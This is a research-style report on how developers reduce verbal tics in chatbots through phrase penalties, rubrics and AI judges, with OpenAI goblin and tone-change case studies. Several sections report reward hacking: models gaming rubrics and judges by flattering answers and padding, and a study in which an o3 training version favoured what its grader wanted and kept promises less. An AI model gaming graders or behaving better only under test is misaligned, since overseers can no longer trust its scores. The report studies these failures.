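A method that kept a running count of names worked much better than a fixed list. The model wrote each story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names. A program kept the count and rejected any set containing a name given to 2% or more of the characters in earlier stories. This reduced the average chance of a shared name to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets, which alone cut the chance by 89%. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally. It would also be harder to apply to phrases, because replacing one often means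 rewriting the sentence. The researchers predict that a ban on "shimmer" would make "glimmer" more common, but they haven't tested this.

### Penalties that change during training

In reinforcement learning, the list can also be updated as new habits appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen model on counselling replies and short stories. Every five training steps, another model read 32 responses, looked for habits the reward model seemed to favour, and added at most one to a list of penalties. An AI judge checked every response against the list, and the response lost 0.5 points of reward for each listed habit it contained.

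Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic". With the changing list, "Okay" also spread until a penalty explicitly covered it. The final models also scored better on outside tests, 60.5 instead of 54.8 for stories and 3.80 instead of 3.37 for counselling.

The list tended to grow. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps and their penalties lapsed, but common ones persisted at low rates. At the end of training, counselling replies still averaged almost two of the listed habits, compared with more than four without penalties.

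This experiment can't show how many of the new habits replaced old ones. Habits also spread when nothing was penalised, and Baldo and colleagues counted only the habits their method had already found. To measure replacement, they would have to penalise a single habit in one copy of the model, leave another copy alone, and compare all the other habits in the two copies.

Too many penalties can teach a model a new bad habit. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a model that was penalized separately for repetition, copying, lack of variety and suspicious patterns. Together the penalties outweighed the positive rewards, and the model learned to echo its prompt as the safest response. Cutting the penalties by 60% to 75% fixed this, and the paper recommends that combined penalties be at most half of a typical positive reward.

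Repetition can also increase when nobody is trying to suppress a phrase. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a small model to write stories that scored well on written criteria, which raised the model's repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6. A revised method, which compared stories in pairs, lowered it to 7.5.

*Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026) proposes training a model without a list, so that its output as a whole matches the distribution of its training text. It reports a 49% improvement over ordinary supervised fine-tuning on one measure of that match. In principle this would prevent displacement, because overusing a replacement phrase would also make the output differ from the training text. But the model would keep any tic that the training text already contained.

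## Rubrics and AI judges as the source of reward

For a complaint that a list of phrases can't capture, such as "it sounds fake", a developer can write a rubric that describes what a response should and shouldn't do. A language model, called an AI judge, then checks each response against the rubric. The judge can score every response written during training and can look for faults that a search expression would miss, such as false warmth. But the model being trained can raise its score without writing better, by exploiting the rubric's wording or the judge's biases.

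### From "it sounds fake" to a score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to fly to Vienna or take the night train, then complains that the reply sounds fake. The complaint could be about a compliment at the start, a neat contrast in the middle or a small lesson at the end. To turn the complaint into a rubric, the developer has to decide which faults to list and how much each one matters.

The table applies one possible rubric to two new replies. Reply A is "Take the train. It's not cheaper, it's just easier, because you go to bed here and wake up in the middle of Vienna. Bring earplugs, since the old carriages rattle like a cutlery drawer." Reply B is "Both options have advantages. The train can be comfortable, while flying is often faster. The best choice depends on your budget, schedule and preferences."

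| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't open with praise | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't use "it's not X, it's Y" | 3 | No | Yes |
| Doesn't use a simile or metaphor | 2 | No | Yes |
| Doesn't end with a general lesson | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The judge gives each criterion a 1 if the reply meets it and a 0 if it doesn't. The formula in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) divides the weighted total by the highest possible total:

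reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here the w's are the weights and the s's are the scores. Reply A gets 5 points out of 10, or 0.5, and Reply B gets 1. Reply B scores higher because it avoids every listed fault, although it doesn't help the user decide. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, training would multiply the ratio of B's probability to A's by e⁵, or about 148.

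The developer could add a sixth criterion that rewards a clear recommendation with a specific reason. A would beat B only if this criterion had a weight above 5, the combined weight of A's two faults. With a weight of 6, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.63. But a third reply, "Take the 21:42, because a bed costs only €49 and you arrive at 07:04", would score 1 even if the model had invented every number. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) proposes testing for this kind of failure by using questions that the available evidence can't answer and checking whether a rubric scores dishonest answers higher than an honest one.

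Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand is slow, so developers often have a model do it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model uses a question and a reference answer to write criteria, which it sorts into essential, important, optional and common pitfalls. Style counts as optional, or "nice-to-have", so a rubric written this way will probably give little weight to the habits users complain about.

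Rubrics written by models may also be too lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, compares rubrics from three models with a version that people had revised. On 200 training examples, all the rubrics gave broadly similar patterns of scores, but the revised one was generally stricter. A model's criteria for prose could also be too lenient, especially about its own habits.

### A rubric for plainer prose

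*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang et al., 2025) describes an attempt to use rubrics to train a model not to write machine-like prose. Researchers at Ant Group and Zhejiang University assembled more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models or both, and used them to train the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on just over 5,000 examples. They called the resulting model Rubicon.

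Their rubric for "plain narrative" tells the judge to mark down "AI-speak" and "preachy-speak". The judge gives 1 to 5 points for each of three criteria: the voice should be calm, concrete and understated; any insights should come from experience rather than lecturing; and the sentences should be short and plain, with sensory details and a natural rhythm. Above all, the response should "feel right", which leaves much of the decision to the judge.

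| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | Fiction | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| WritingBench | Many kinds of writing | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| Judgemark v2 | Judging creative writing | 56.2 | 69.2 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.4 | 79.6 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| Collie | Writing under constraints | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| IFScale | Following many instructions at once | 54.7 | 60.8 |

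The average of the seven scores rose from 65.3 to 70.5, passing the 68.1 scored by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. More than a third of the gain came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing, not how well it writes. None of the seven scores counts tics. Huang and colleagues also had people rate responses, and they say standard tests did not consistently reflect those ratings.

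The Rubicon paper's own example of the new style raises doubts about it. The question was "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original model replied that it has no personal experiences and offered to help the user reflect. Rubicon made up a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The story has the physical details that the rubric rewards, but also "a symphony of ache" and a mountain that was "not a challenge to conquer, but a companion in the act of becoming". Forum users complain about this "not X, but Y" contrast, and here it appears in a sample chosen to illustrate plain writing. One sample can't show how often Rubicon writes this way, but the judge's standard for plain prose evidently allowed it.

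Their rubric for creativity and empathy could also make a common complaint worse. It rewards "novel reframing" and "transformative potential", but the forum user at the start of this report objected to "unsolicited reframing".

The researchers also found that rubrics for different skills can work against each other. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered the Collie score by 6.0 points and the IFEval score by 5.9. Training only on instruction-following lowered the emotional intelligence score by 2.2. They called this the seesaw effect and reduced it by training on instructions first and creative tasks afterwards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared Rubicon with the original model and found that it was better on several open-ended tests but worse on two tests of instruction-following.

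### Praising the question and the answer

In its early training runs, Rubicon quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. Huang and colleagues looked through responses with suspiciously high rewards, found recurring tricks, and wrote another rubric against two of them: praising the user's question and praising the response itself. A sentence such as "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response" gives the user no information, but a judge may take it as evidence that the response is good.

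In later training, any response with either habit scored zero, whatever its merits. The researchers say this prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had ruined earlier runs and allowed them to train for longer.

The check for opening praise covers only praise of the question in the first sentence. "This is a great question" fails, but "You're clearly someone who thinks deeply about this" might pass because it praises the user. Training with this check could cause displacement, where the model stops praising the question and flatters the user instead.

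Moonshot AI banned the same two habits, opening compliments and sentences explaining why the response was good, when it trained Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the model wrote several responses to each prompt and then judged them in pairs. Three core rubrics covered clarity, natural conversation and objectivity, and under the third, the judge marked down flattery. The two bans were stricter rules meant to prevent gaming. Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

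Kimi K2 won 85.0% of creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, an automatic test with an AI judge, while the six other models that Moonshot listed won between 54.6% and 72.8%. By July 2025, it ranked fifth on the public Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 votes. These results reflect the whole training process, so they don't show what the rubrics contributed.

Moonshot warns that, as a side effect, the model may sometimes overstate its certainty, but does not report how often. The rules also discouraged disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the rubric for clarity favoured one definite answer when a user asked for a choice. That criterion would have counted against Reply B in the Vienna example. But if someone asks which of two job offers to accept and gives few details, it also favours "Take the first" over a reply that explains what the choice depends on.

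### Higher scores for worse responses

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still favour the worse response. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its responses with those it gave before this training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

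*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, after training with a rubric, completeness rose by 1.07 on a seven-point scale, but conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a particular medical fact, so the model learned to include more. It could also meet some of the safety criteria by adding a stock sentence about consulting a healthcare provider, without otherwise addressing safety.

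The Vienna rubric has the opposite bias. Four of its five criteria reward the absence of something, so a short, empty reply scores well. A style rubric therefore needs some criteria that reward the presence of a quality and some that reward the absence of one, and the developer has to check what happens to the qualities that no criterion covers.

Training on a rubric doesn't always make responses longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment in which each of 402 prompts had complex instructions and about seven criteria from experts. The average score on held-back prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the responses became 33% shorter. The experiment used the same 81 held-back prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the gain on new prompts is probably smaller.

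*Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes a badly worded criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add one that the rubric lacks. Reply B meets all five criteria in the Vienna rubric, so it would score 1 whichever of them the developer left out.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. In *AMARIS* (2026), a model revises part of the rubric during training, while a fixed set of criteria stays in place. A sample entry in the method's instructions warns that a model can use sarcasm to satisfy a criterion for wit. Revising the rubric this way could also catch new tics, provided the model reviewing the responses recognises them as faults.

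### The tastes of the judge

Even a complete rubric depends on how the judge reads it. As earlier sections described, judges have chosen flattering responses more often than people do, and have missed most of the passages that copy-editors marked as slop. A judge biased toward long or polished text can apply that bias through any loosely worded criterion. If it wrongly credits one of ten equally weighted criteria because a long response seems thorough, the reward rises by only 0.1, but training can turn a bonus that small into a large change, as earlier examples showed.

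To detect such errors, *Rubric Dropout* scores each response twice, with the judge used in training and with a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. But the stronger judge is also imperfect, and if both judges reward the same tic, the gap won't reveal it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give the judge a known bias. This lets them see when the measured reward starts to diverge from the intended one, and compare biases by how easily a model discovers and exploits them. A developer could apply the same approach to style, for example by giving a judge a slight preference for em dashes and testing whether the usual checks detect their spread.

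A judge may also favour writing like its own. The research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). If a developer used such a judge to compare human examples with a model's responses, the better human writing could lose.

The effect on reinforcement learning is less obvious, because the competing responses usually all come from one model. Kimi K2's training method subtracts the average reward for a prompt's responses from the reward of each one, so a bonus given equally to every machine-written response would cancel out. A judge does harm when it gives a larger bonus to the responses most typical of the model, because training then makes such responses even more common.

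This is a particular risk for Kimi K2, which judged its own responses. Moonshot kept updating the judge on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers, and reports that this improved its more subjective judgements. Such training may well help with reasoning and factual accuracy, but it is less clear how it would teach a judge to recognise a stale metaphor.

Subtracting the average also cancels a criterion's penalty for a tic if every response to a prompt contains the tic, just as raters can't vote against a phrase that appears in both responses.

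### Learning what the grader likes

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and behave accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked an OpenAI model still in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

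To measure the tendency, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They did this by fine-tuning the copies on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, which spell out the same steps over several lines. The other copy read the reverse. Both then did ordinary coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

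grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate when the grader dislikes them

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A negative gap would mean the model had sided with OpenAI's leadership. The comparison also rules out the simpler explanation that the model used comprehensions more just because the documents mentioned them. That would have raised the rate in both copies and cancelled out in the gap.

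Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Using three neutral features of coding style, they set the grader against the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps stayed small when they set the other authorities against each other.

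In a test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. Late in training, whether it kept the promise also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than it had early on.

The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on its rewards, the gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the ordinary version. They then trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to please.

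This experiment did not show the same effect with prose, and the o3 versions were unfinished models. But the choice between a comprehension and a loop resembles many choices in writing, because either can be right and the user usually hasn't asked for one. A model trained with a rubric against flowery language could learn to avoid it only when there are signs of grading. Its writing would then look better in tests than in conversations. A developer could check for this by counting the same tics in formal tests and in ordinary chats with similar requests.

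### Detailed rules or general principles

Rubrics can contain exact rules, such as Moonshot's ban on opening compliments, or broad aims, such as Huang and colleagues' wish for a story to "feel right". OpenAI has faced a similar choice in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The Spec is the standard the company says it is working towards, though it isn't a scoring rubric. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an earlier version with a section called "Use appropriate style", which gave default guidance on matters such as bullet points.

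On 29 October 2026, OpenAI retired most of this detailed guidance. The company wants style to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, gives the broader reason that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new Spec warns against models that follow instructions only literally and against any model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

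The evidence on complaints supports part of this reasoning. Wikipedia editors object to an enthusiastic tone while students object to a neutral one, so no single rule about tone would satisfy both. A ban on lists would improve many conversations but make recipes harder to follow.

But a model that adapts to people's preferences first has to learn them, and the easiest evidence to collect is whether people seem pleased, which is how flattery earns rewards. OpenAI has kept a firmer default against this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively and not tell people what they seem to want to hear. Mowshowitz objects instead that the revision removed or played down phrases such as "love humanity" and "be curious", which he believes describe character, not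 just style.

One advantage of exact rules is that outsiders can inspect them. Moonshot published its rules, so readers can see why they might make Kimi K2 overconfident. Readers can also see that Huang and colleagues' rubric doesn't match the sample response published next to it. OpenAI said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a core reason for having a Spec was its belief in AI that more people can "understand, and help shape". In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) also see advantages for society in such documents, but note that developers have little independent guidance on how to write them.

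*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* proposes writing separate criteria for each prompt and using small programs to check its hard constraints. Applied to style, this would let a developer write a rule against lists in a condolence message and a rule in favour of them in a recipe. Anyone could inspect both rules if the developer published them.

OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec. When the guidance was detailed, a user who disliked a response could point to the sentence in the guidance that it violated. Now that style is supposed to follow people's preferences, the user has to show that the model misjudged their preferences, and other users can't easily check whether it did.

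## What happened in released models after complaints

Companies usually announce a change of style in a sentence or two, without explaining which complaint prompted it or what they changed in training. OpenAI gave more detail in April 2026, when it traced a rise in goblin metaphors to one of the rewards it used in training. For most other changes, outsiders have only the company's announcements, its sample responses and users' reactions.

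### How the goblins came to light

After OpenAI released GPT‑5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to check for those words too. OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often.

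The users had complained about tone, and "goblin" got onto the list only because one employee had noticed the word. OpenAI doesn't explain what happened to the overfamiliarity. The increased use of "goblin" didn't look especially alarming at the time, perhaps because the word was still rare after becoming 2.75 times as common.

GPT‑5.4 brought a bigger increase in March 2026, and this time users noticed the creatures too. OpenAI then compared responses by the personality that users had selected in their settings. One option, "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension "through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblins. Dividing each share of goblins by the matching share of responses gives

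(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, then, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

### A reward for playfulness

The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. To find out whether any reward favoured goblins, the company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

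A reward with no bias for or against goblins would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that could give 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring goblins in 16 of them. Chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 about 1.3% of the time. The true number of datasets may well be larger, which would make chance a less likely explanation. But OpenAI singled out this reward because it stood out from the others, and the more rewards a company checks, the more likely one is to stand out by chance.

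The company also doesn't say how much higher the scores were. Under the odds formula given earlier, even a small bonus can make a phrase several times as common.

The audit can't show that the reward favoured the word itself, because a response that compares a software bug to a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a small fault in your code", leaving the rest of the response unchanged and scoring it again. If the score barely changed, the reward came from the jokes that appeared alongside the word, though training would have made the word more common either way.

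### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

Suppose ChatGPT writes 400,000 responses, and the 10,000 written with the Nerdy personality mention goblins 78 times while the other 390,000 mention them 39 times. If training triples both rates, the totals become 234 and 117. Users who never chose the Nerdy personality would still rarely see a goblin mentioned, but the responses they receive would contain 78 more mentions in total.

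If the model learns to write as though the bonus applied everywhere, the odds formula predicts that a rare word's frequency will rise by the same proportion in every condition. That would leave the 78-fold gap unchanged, so it can't have created the gap. The playful system prompt is an obvious candidate for the cause, since the model received it only in the Nerdy condition.

OpenAI describes a loop that could then carry the habit into later models. The reward favours playful responses, some of which contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. The company reuses some of these responses as examples in supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns to imitate them. A search of GPT‑5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and also turned up other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate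 of how much of the increase came from this reuse and how much came directly from the reward.

### Getting rid of them

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT‑5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. If Nerdy users moved to other settings and saw goblins mentioned at the usual rate there, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words.

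These changes came too late for GPT‑5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT‑5.4 did. Removing a style setting doesn't undo what a model has already learned from examples of that style.

Employees noticed the mentions of goblins as soon as they began testing GPT‑5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. This is the weakest of the fixes, since models often fail to follow such instructions, and naming a word can make it more likely to appear. OpenAI also published a command that users who like the goblins can run to remove the instruction.

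OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that deleted every example with an overused animal could also delete good answers, such as those about pond life. Someone has to read the examples to decide which mentions belong.

The case shows that rewarding a desired style can create an unwanted tic. It isn't evidence of displacement, because OpenAI was encouraging playfulness when the goblins spread, not suppressing another habit. OpenAI could test for displacement by comparing the metaphors of models trained with and without the filter, to see whether other characters, such as wizards or pirates, replaced the goblins. It has published no such comparison.

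### Changes of tone since GPT‑5

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT‑4o update for being too flattering. Many users then found GPT‑5, released that August, too cold. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025), they complained that its answers were shorter and less engaging, even to simple questions. They also complained about its speed and how many prompts they could send, so a count of angry posts would have overstated the objection to its style.

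OpenAI responded within days and has adjusted the tone many times since. The table draws on the company's announcements, most of them in its *Model Release Notes*.

| Date | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT‑5 | Warmer and friendlier |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT‑5.1 Instant | Warmer by default and more conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT‑5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone |
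| 10 February 2026 | GPT‑5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT‑5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less overbearing |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT‑5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT‑5.5 Instant | Shorter, with fewer emojis and follow-up questions |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT‑5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses |

The announcements describe what OpenAI intended, and almost none give figures. Length is an exception, as eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reports that the May 2026 model used about 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines. Nine months earlier, users had complained that GPT‑5's answers were too short.

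The warmer GPT‑5 of August 2025 was supposed to add small touches like "Good question" and "Great start". BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes OpenAI's assurance that these were "not flattery" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. That may be true of whatever the tests measured, but a developer was already complaining in the OpenAI forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* that "Great question!" had begun "leaking into responses" where it hadn't appeared before. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* also reported a backlash.

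OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) illustrates the model's warmer style with a user who feels stressed and wants relaxation tips. The older model's reply begins with a list, while the new one's begins "I've got you, Ron" and mentions everything Ron has going on lately. Some readers will find this kind, and others will find it presumptuous coming from software. Users who complained of overfamiliarity after the launch may have been objecting to the style OpenAI was advertising.

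In another example from that announcement, a user has spilled coffee before a meeting, and the new model ends its answer with "Take a breath. You're good." Four months later, OpenAI listed "Stop. Take a breath." among the phrases it was cutting back. By then it acknowledged that GPT‑5.2 Instant could feel "cringe", sound overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions.

### Overcorrection or different users?

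These reversals could be overcorrection, in which the company makes the model too warm after complaints about coldness, then too cold after complaints about warmth. They could also happen without any user changing their mind, if different users complain about each release. Suppose 30 users in 100 want a warm chatbot, 30 want a reserved one and 40 don't mind. The first 30 would complain about a reserved model and the other 30 about a warm one, so the complaints on the forum would reverse each time the company switched between the two.

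If the problem is overcorrection, most users would accept a middle setting, and the company can find it by making smaller changes. If users' tastes are divided, a middle setting might leave both groups mildly dissatisfied, and adjusting the default more carefully wouldn't help.

The speed of the reaction in August 2025 suggests that the new complaints came from different users, because people who had wanted a warmer GPT‑5 were unlikely to tire of "Good question" on the day it arrived. Overcorrection or growing fatigue from repetition fits "Take a breath" better, because that phrase went from a selling point to a fault over several months.

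Some users may complain about a change in either direction because they dislike change itself. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) notes that people have formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and have rebelled when it changed. The developer on the forum had a practical reason to object, having nearly finished building a product on GPT‑5.

OpenAI could separate these explanations by checking whether the same users called GPT‑5 cold and GPT‑5.1 overfamiliar. Better still, it could ask a random sample of users the same questions after each release. It hasn't published either comparison. It has said it wants ChatGPT's personality to be more consistent across updates, which would at least reduce complaints about change itself.

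### One question, two answers

TechRadar's *‘We heard your feedback loud and clear’* takes its title from OpenAI's description of GPT‑5.3 Instant. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), shows old and new responses to the same questions. In one example, a user asks, "why can't i find love in san francisco", and GPT‑5.2 begins with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". OpenAI calls this opening unnecessary and unhelpful, and praises GPT‑5.3 for going straight to the answer.

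The new answer does drop that sentence, but it keeps reassuring the user.

| Part of the answer | GPT‑5.2 Instant | GPT‑5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "you're not broken, and it's not just you" | Smart, attractive people struggle too, usually not because anything is wrong with them |
| Later | "None of those mean you're unlovable" | "You might not be the problem" |
| Near the end | Offers to diagnose the problem "instead of just blaming the city" | "Not a personal failure" |

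The user never said they felt broken, unlovable or to blame. A test that searched for "you're not broken" would pass the new answer, even though the answer offers unrequested comfort at the beginning, middle and end. GPT‑5.3 also writes that dating in San Francisco is harder for "high-quality people" and lists what the user tends to want from a relationship. That list may draw on earlier chats, but it resembles the assumptions about emotions that OpenAI said it was reducing.

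This example illustrates displacement, since other sentences serve the same purpose as the one that disappeared. It can't show how often that happens, because OpenAI chose the example and each model might answer differently on another try. The old answer also contained some reassurance later on, so some of the reassurance in the new answer may have carried over rather than replaced the missing sentence.

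Measuring the change would require many emotional questions and readers to mark every unrequested reassurance, however it was worded. If 60% of the old model's answers contained one, reliably detecting a fall to 50% would take about 400 answers from each model.

The other examples are mixed. GPT‑5.2's answer about the biggest baseball signing of the winter uses the "not just X, it's Y" construction twice, as in "It's not just a signing — it's a signal". GPT‑5.3's answer uses it three times, but is longer. In GPT‑5.2's poem about a postman's last day, his hands tremble "not from age, but from the tenderness of leaving". GPT‑5.3's poem has no such contrast, and its details are more specific, such as a stoop with a chipped blue rail. It also ends with a mailbox emoji.

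Both baseball answers end by offering more with the words "If you want". GPT‑5.3's offer is a teaser that hints at a surprising signal about the league's future. OpenAI's announcement presented this answer as an improvement, but 13 days later the company released an update to reduce such teasers.

Some changes in tone also changed what the model would do. When a user asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, GPT‑5.2 began by saying that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target. GPT‑5.3 dropped this preamble, which OpenAI presents as needless, but it also offered to calculate the launch angle for a given target distance, which GPT‑5.2 had declined to do. A user might welcome both changes, but only the first is a matter of style, and a rater who preferred GPT‑5.3's answer could have been rewarding either.

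OpenAI says it still has work to do on other languages, and that ChatGPT's style in Japanese and Korean can sound stilted or too literal.

### The em-dash instruction

In November 2025 OpenAI responded to one of the most common complaints, about em dashes, without changing ChatGPT's default style. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now follow custom instructions not to use them. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that the chatbot had not followed such instructions before.

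Ignoring an explicit request to avoid dashes is a clearer fault than simply using them, because people can recognize it whatever they think of dashes. It is also easier to turn into a training signal. The developer tells the model not to use dashes, searches the response for them, and rewards their absence. The reward applies only when the model is given that instruction, so it doesn't affect people who like dashes.

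The fix reaches only users who ask for it. If 2% of users wrote the instruction, and they used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, the total number of em dashes would fall by only about 2%. OpenAI's samples of GPT‑5.3, published four months later, still contain many em dashes. People reading text that others produced with ChatGPT can't write the instruction for them, including the Wikipedia editors and forum users whose complaints helped make the em dash notorious.

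### Settings for divided tastes

When OpenAI made GPT‑5 warmer in August 2025, Altman called customisation "the real solution". In November the company offered eight styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Fidji Simo, another OpenAI executive, said that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs", as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI later added controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis, each of which can be set to more, less or default, according to Tech Digest. Users can also adjust headings and lists.

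If tastes are divided, letting users choose a style is better than moving one default back and forth. Someone who chooses Efficient tells OpenAI a preference it would otherwise have to guess from clicks. Anthropic also lets people choose a writing style for Claude and describe the tone and formatting they want.

But a setting can't remove a habit that all the styles share. Someone who switches from Friendly to Professional may get fewer exclamation marks but just as many neat contrasts. Settings also help only the people who use them, and many people who dislike a response won't know which setting would fix it. OpenAI refers users to these settings in its advice on model changes, but a "warmth" setting might work differently in the next model.

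Training a style used for 2.5% of responses also changed the other 97.5%, so users who had never chosen it got some of its habits, including the goblins. OpenAI could avoid this by creating each style with only a system prompt and no special reward. But the model would then have to follow the prompt well, and training with a reward is one way to teach it that.

More options also make tics harder to detect. If a phrase went from 0% to 20% of responses in a style that accounts for 2.5% of all responses, it would appear in only 0.5% of the total. A developer who looked only at the total could miss it, so each style needs its own count. Three controls with three positions each, combined with eight styles, give 216 combinations, and no one is likely to check them all for every phrase.

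With GPT‑6, OpenAI has moved some of these decisions to the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026 describe a feature that chooses between text, visuals and interactive tools according to the question, and still uses plain text when that works best. Users could then avoid having to ask for fewer bullet points every time, but a user who wanted a paragraph and got a diagram has to find out how to override the choice.

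### When shorter answers cost something

Anthropic has reported that one attempt to fix a style problem damaged something else. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, tended to be verbose. Before the release, the company added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding product, that limited final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25 words.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a system prompt instruction that set word limits. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with it, and Anthropic released it on 16 April, while already investigating users' complaints about Claude's work. The company then removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the word limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the previous model, and Anthropic withdrew them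 on 20 April.

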